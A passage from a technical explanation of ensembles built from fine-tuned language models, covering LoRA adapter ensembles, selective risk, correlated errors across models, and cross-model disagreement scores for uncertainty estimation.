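| Packed-Ensemble of four | About 1, more if widened | 0.5 to 2.3 | 0.7 to 2.3 | −1.8 to +1.4 | No better than one ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
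| Ordinary distillation | The ensemble plus one | 1 | 1 | −3.3 | Worse at error detection than distribution distillation |
| Distribution distillation | The ensemble plus one | About 1 | About 1 | Small | Better at error detection than one ordinary network |

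## Members built from the same pretrained model

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long first stage of training on a broad collection of text. Few teams can afford to pretrain several models, so the members of an ensemble are usually copies of one pretrained model, each fine-tuned (trained briefly on the task) with a different random seed. Averaging these copies usually improves accuracy, and in one large test it let the system answer more questions while keeping its error rate within a strict limit. But the copies start with the same features and can inherit the same mistakes, and neither averaging the copies nor measuring their disagreement can reveal those shared mistakes.

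### What is left after rejecting every disagreement

Suppose several models each get 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the system answers only when they all agree. The table shows three cases. In the middle one, every model gets the same 50 questions wrong and makes its other 50 errors independently on the remaining 950.

| Errors | Two models: answered | Wrong | Selective risk | Five models: answered | Wrong | Selective risk |
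|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 820 | 10 | 1.2% | 590 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Half shared | 905 | 53 | 5.8% | 775 | 50 | 6.5% |
| Fully shared | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

Two independent models are both wrong on only 10 questions, and the system rejects the 180 that exactly one of them gets wrong. If the models share all their errors, they never disagree, so the system rejects nothing and does no better than one model. Averaging their confidence also fails if the models are equally confident in their answers, as on the definite inputs in the theorem on averaging.

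In the middle case, adding three models slightly raises the selective risk. The extra models remove the last few independent errors, but the 50 shared errors remain, and the system rejects 225 questions instead of 95. A majority vote would have answered nearly all of those 225 correctly.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning all the weights would require a full copy of the model for every member. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W^*$ and trains a small correction to it, called an adapter. Member $m$ then uses

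$$W_m = W^* + \alpha B_m A_m,$$

where $W^*$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B_m$ is $d$ by $r$, $A_m$ is $r$ by $k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The rank $r$ is small. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. BatchEnsemble, by contrast, multiplies the shared weights by each member's own numbers.

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, built such ensembles from LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters. The model takes up 25 GB on disk and loads onto a graphics processor in about six seconds, while each adapter takes up 30 MB and loads in a tenth of a second. Five members therefore need about 25.2 GB of storage, instead of the 125 GB needed for five full copies of the model.

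Sharing the pretrained weights does little to reduce the computation for each prediction. In the first layer with an adapter, the product of $W^*$ and the input is the same for every member. But the members' outputs from that layer differ, so every later layer has to process a different input for each member. Five members therefore need about five times as much computation as one.

$B_m$ starts at zero, so every member begins as a copy of the pretrained model. The members become different during training because $A_m$ starts with different random values and because they see the training examples in a different order. Wang and colleagues found that either source of randomness alone was enough for a useful ensemble, and that the order of the examples contributed more. Fort and colleagues had found the opposite for image classifiers trained from scratch. The shared starting point may not explain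 the difference, because *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also found a larger benefit from data order in language models that were pretrained separately.

### Adapter ensembles on multiple-choice questions

Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of five adapters on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Averaging the adapters' predictions usually improved both accuracy and calibration, while Monte Carlo dropout on a single adapter helped only slightly. Ensembles with only the last layer fine-tuned were much less accurate, scoring 52% on CommonsenseQA compared with 83% for the adapter ensembles.

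The study doesn't report selective risk or error-detection AUROC, but its calibration figures show how confident the ensemble was in its remaining mistakes. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the ensemble had only 411 training examples and was 41% accurate, with a calibration error of 40 points. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 81%. Its confidence in wrong answers then averaged at least 68%, even if its confidence in every correct answer was 100%. The averaged probability can be that high only if the members put most of their probability on the same wrong option.

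Wang and colleagues found that calibration usually improved when they penalised members for moving away from the pretrained model or stopped their training early. But when they applied either method strongly, the benefit of ensembling could disappear because the members hardly differed. A very strong penalty on the size of $B_m$ caused this problem least.

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, examined right and wrong answers separately, using five LoRA adapters on Mistral-7b. After a few passes through the training data, the loss on new questions rose while accuracy barely fell, a sign that the members were becoming more confident in their mistakes. On CommonsenseQA, averaging offset much of this because the members became confident in different answers. On two groups of MMLU questions, the ensemble was no better than a single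 member, which Balabanov and Linander attribute to the small training sets.

They also trained an ensemble on CommonsenseQA and tested it on MMLU. Many of its wrong answers to science and mathematics questions had high total entropy but low mutual information, as in the coin-toss example, so a system that rejects by disagreement alone would accept them. With further training, total entropy fell on the social science questions, and the ensemble gave some confident wrong answers, which neither score would catch.

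Some of the apparent benefit of an adapter ensemble may come from the adapters themselves. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) found that a single model with an adapter was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 full models in most of its experiments. It suggests that training fewer weights helps calibration, and it recommends a low rank unless accuracy requires a higher one. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (2024) reduces storage further by giving each member only BatchEnsemble's rank-one vectors and fine-tuning the shared model with LoRA.

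Averaging adapters can also sharply reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. On familiar data, an adapter ensemble was 85.7% accurate, compared with 80.6% for a single adapter. On PadChest, a set of chest X-rays that differed from the training data, the ensemble was 72.6% accurate, compared with 91.4% for the single adapter. Averaging equally good models rarely lowers accuracy this much, so some members were probably much worse on PadChest than the single adapter.

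### Selective visual question answering

The most direct evidence on selective prediction comes from models that answer questions about photographs. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on two datasets. On VQAv2, the models answer questions about single images by choosing from 3,129 possible answers. On NLVR2, they decide whether a statement about a pair of images is true.

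Their own method is a form of variational inference. To answer a question, it draws 64 sets of weights from the learned distributions and combines the 64 predictions, or uses only the average weights to save time. They compared this with ordinary training and Monte Carlo dropout, then combined each method with a deep ensemble of three models. The table shows the highest coverage at 1% selective risk for BEiT-3 large, the strongest of the three models they tested.

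| Method | Passes per model | VQAv2, one model | VQAv2, three models | NLVR2, one model | NLVR2, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 32.2% | 37.0% | 41.1% | 53.2% |
| Variational, average weights | 1 | 35.4% | 36.8% | 31.1% | 43.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64 | 34.5% | 38.1% | 44.7% | 53.2% |
| Variational, 64 draws | 64 | 37.1% | 38.0% | 49.2% | 52.2% |

In every row, three models had higher coverage at this risk than a single model, and the same was true of the two weaker models. So members that share a pretrained model can still differ enough to improve selective prediction. With ordinary training, accuracy on VQAv2 rose only from 78.6% to 79.5%, so better ranking probably contributed to the 4.8-point gain in coverage.

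The gain was much smaller for the variational method, which already averages over many sets of weights. A single variational model had about the same coverage on VQAv2 as an ensemble of three ordinary models. It needs one training run instead of three, but 64 forward passes per question instead of three. At a looser target of 5% risk, the ordinary ensemble had higher coverage, at 66.3% against 64.7%.

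The gains on NLVR2 look larger. For the smaller BEiT-3 base, an ordinary ensemble raised coverage at 1% risk from 11.6% to 26.1%. But Wieczorek and colleagues call the NLVR2 ensemble results mixed. They warn that the dataset is small, which may make results at strict risk levels very sensitive to individual examples, though they say confirming this would take further study. One sign of instability is that the variational model with average weights was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model on NLVR2 but had ten points less coverage. The smaller gains on VQAv2 are the better guide because that dataset is much larger.

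All these coverages are also slightly optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the test questions. When they instead chose thresholds for a 1% risk on separate VQAv2 questions, BEiT-3 large had an actual risk of about 1.2%.

The variational results with 64 draws use a score that combines averaged confidence with disagreement:

$$c(x) = \bar p_k - s_k,$$

where $k$ is the predicted class and $s_k$ is the standard deviation of its probability across the draws. Suppose three draws each give the top class a probability of 0.80, while on another input they give it 0.99, 0.99 and 0.42. The average is 0.80 both times, but the scores are 0.80 and 0.47. For BEiT-3 base on NLVR2, this score raised coverage at 0.5% risk from 10.6% to 15.4% compared with the average alone. It made almost no difference at 5% risk and gave no systematic benefit with dropout. Disagreement can therefore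 be useful as a correction to averaged confidence, even though it usually ranks errors poorly on its own.

When fine-tuning ran too long, selective prediction got worse first at strict risk levels and then at looser ones, and accuracy fell last. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore used average coverage at risks from 1% to 5% to decide when to stop training. The earlier decline in selective prediction fits Balabanov and Linander's finding that confidence in wrong predictions rises while accuracy holds steady.

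### How often language models make the same mistake

An ensemble could instead combine models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are by measuring how often each pair chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard.

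| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |

A system that rejected every question on which a typical pair of Helm models disagreed would catch about 40% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 67% if their wrong answers were random. These percentages do not measure how often both models are wrong, which also affects selective risk.

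Pairs of models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did pairs with the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The most accurate members of an ensemble may therefore be the least useful for checking one another. Some of these shared errors may be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key, which accurate models would be especially likely to have in common.

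Larger groups still disagree on most of the questions they all get wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models answered 160 of more than 12,000 questions incorrectly. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did so on six more. A disagreement score would miss those seven almost completely but would have some chance of flagging the rest.

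### Do members need separate pretraining?

Models fine-tuned from the same base also share errors, as the earlier example of two judge models showed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether separate pretraining reduces these shared errors. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times.

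The 25 resulting networks for each task were reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Their accuracy on familiar data varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several responses and the others to score its choice. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the first model gave the choice higher scores than those from other runs did, so they shared some of the first model's overestimates. The gap persisted in the larger models.

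Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles of five with different fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than a single reward model. But separate pretraining did not remove every shared error. In one example, every member of an ensemble gave a positive score to a long reply that failed to answer the user. The tests measured the quality of the chosen responses, not selective risk. They are also harsher than ordinary use, because searching for the highest-scoring response tends to find the reward models' mistakes.

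*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found a similar pattern with 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds. After fine-tuning on the same task, some generalised well to unfamiliar examples and others never did. The researchers then fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 data orders each. Results varied much less between runs from the same pretrained model than between runs from different ones, except for models on the border between success and failure.

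Using more fine-tuning seeds would therefore probably not stop an ensemble from failing on unfamiliar inputs if its shared pretrained model generalises poorly. Accuracy on familiar data would do little to reveal the problem, since models that never generalised scored as well on it as those that did. Both studies support using members from different pretraining runs, although neither tested how much this improves error detection.

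### Disagreement over generated text

In classification, every member assigns probabilities to the same list of answers, so a system can average the probabilities or count votes. Free text has no such list, and different strings, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", can have the same meaning. Models from different companies may also split text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to combine. A disagreement score for free text therefore has to compare the meanings of whole responses.

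Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, do this using only the generated text. Their method keeps the answer of one model and uses $M$ models to score it. It draws $n$ responses from each model and measures the similarity $s$ of pairs of responses, for example by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. It then calculates

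$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,k} s(r_j, r_k), \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M n^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{j,k} s\left(r_j, r_k^{(m)}\right),$$

where $r_j$ is a response from the model being scored and $r_k^{(m)}$ is one from model $m$. $U_{\text{own}}$ measures how inconsistent the model is with itself. The difference $U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{own}}$ measures the extra disagreement with the other models, and the researchers treat it as knowledge uncertainty.

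The table gives three simple cases in which similarity is 1 when answers are the same and 0 when they differ. In each case, every model gives many responses, and the scored model is not counted among the others.

| Model being scored | Other models | $U_{\text{own}}$ | $U_{\text{total}}$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives X and Y equally often | Do the same | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always gives X | Never give X | 0 | 1 | 1 |
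| Always gives X | Always give X | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated sampling from one model cannot detect a mistake in the second row, because the model gives the same answer every time, but comparing its answer with those of the other models can. If X is wrong in the last row, none of the scores detects the error. Unlike mutual information, the difference $U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{own}}$ can be negative. For example, if the model being scored gives X 60% of the time and Y otherwise, and the others always give X, then $U_{\text{own}}$ is 0.48 and $U_{\text{total}}$ is 0.40.

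Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks. They drew two responses from each model for $U_{\text{total}}$ and ten from a single model for $U_{\text{own}}$, so both scores used ten samples. They report that $U_{\text{total}}$ was consistently better at both error detection and selective prediction. Both scores rank the same model's answers, so the comparison isolates the quality of the ranking.

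The other models were most useful where the first model was most consistent with itself. Among the 5% of responses with the lowest $U_{\text{own}}$, wrong answers had significantly more cross-model disagreement than right ones. This difference shrank as the first model became less consistent. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions. On open-ended tasks, two models can give different responses that are both good.

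The choice of members matters as much here as it does for class labels. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that if the other models are nearly identical to the first, such as copies with noise added, the difference between their answers will be close to zero even when the first model's answer is wrong. Several adapters on one pretrained model could have the same problem. Models from different companies avoid the most obvious overlap, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest they will still share many errors, perhaps more as models become more accurate.

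Free text also makes it harder to tell which answers are wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge the correctness of answers from five models, one of which was a smaller Llama. In a test on the leaderboard data, Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks shared mistakes as correct. The judges in that test treated their own answers as correct, so a judge that can check responses against a reference answer should be less prone to this.

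When only one model is available, a system can combine its answers to several versions of the same question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a model multiple-choice questions about music with the options in different orders, matches the probabilities back to the original options and averages them. If the answer changes with the order, the model was probably responding to an option's position instead of the music, which is a reason to abstain. Reordering gave a larger accuracy gain and a stronger abstention signal than the other variations in the study. But every version of the question goes through the same weights, so a mistake that does not depend on the order looks just as certain as a correct answer.
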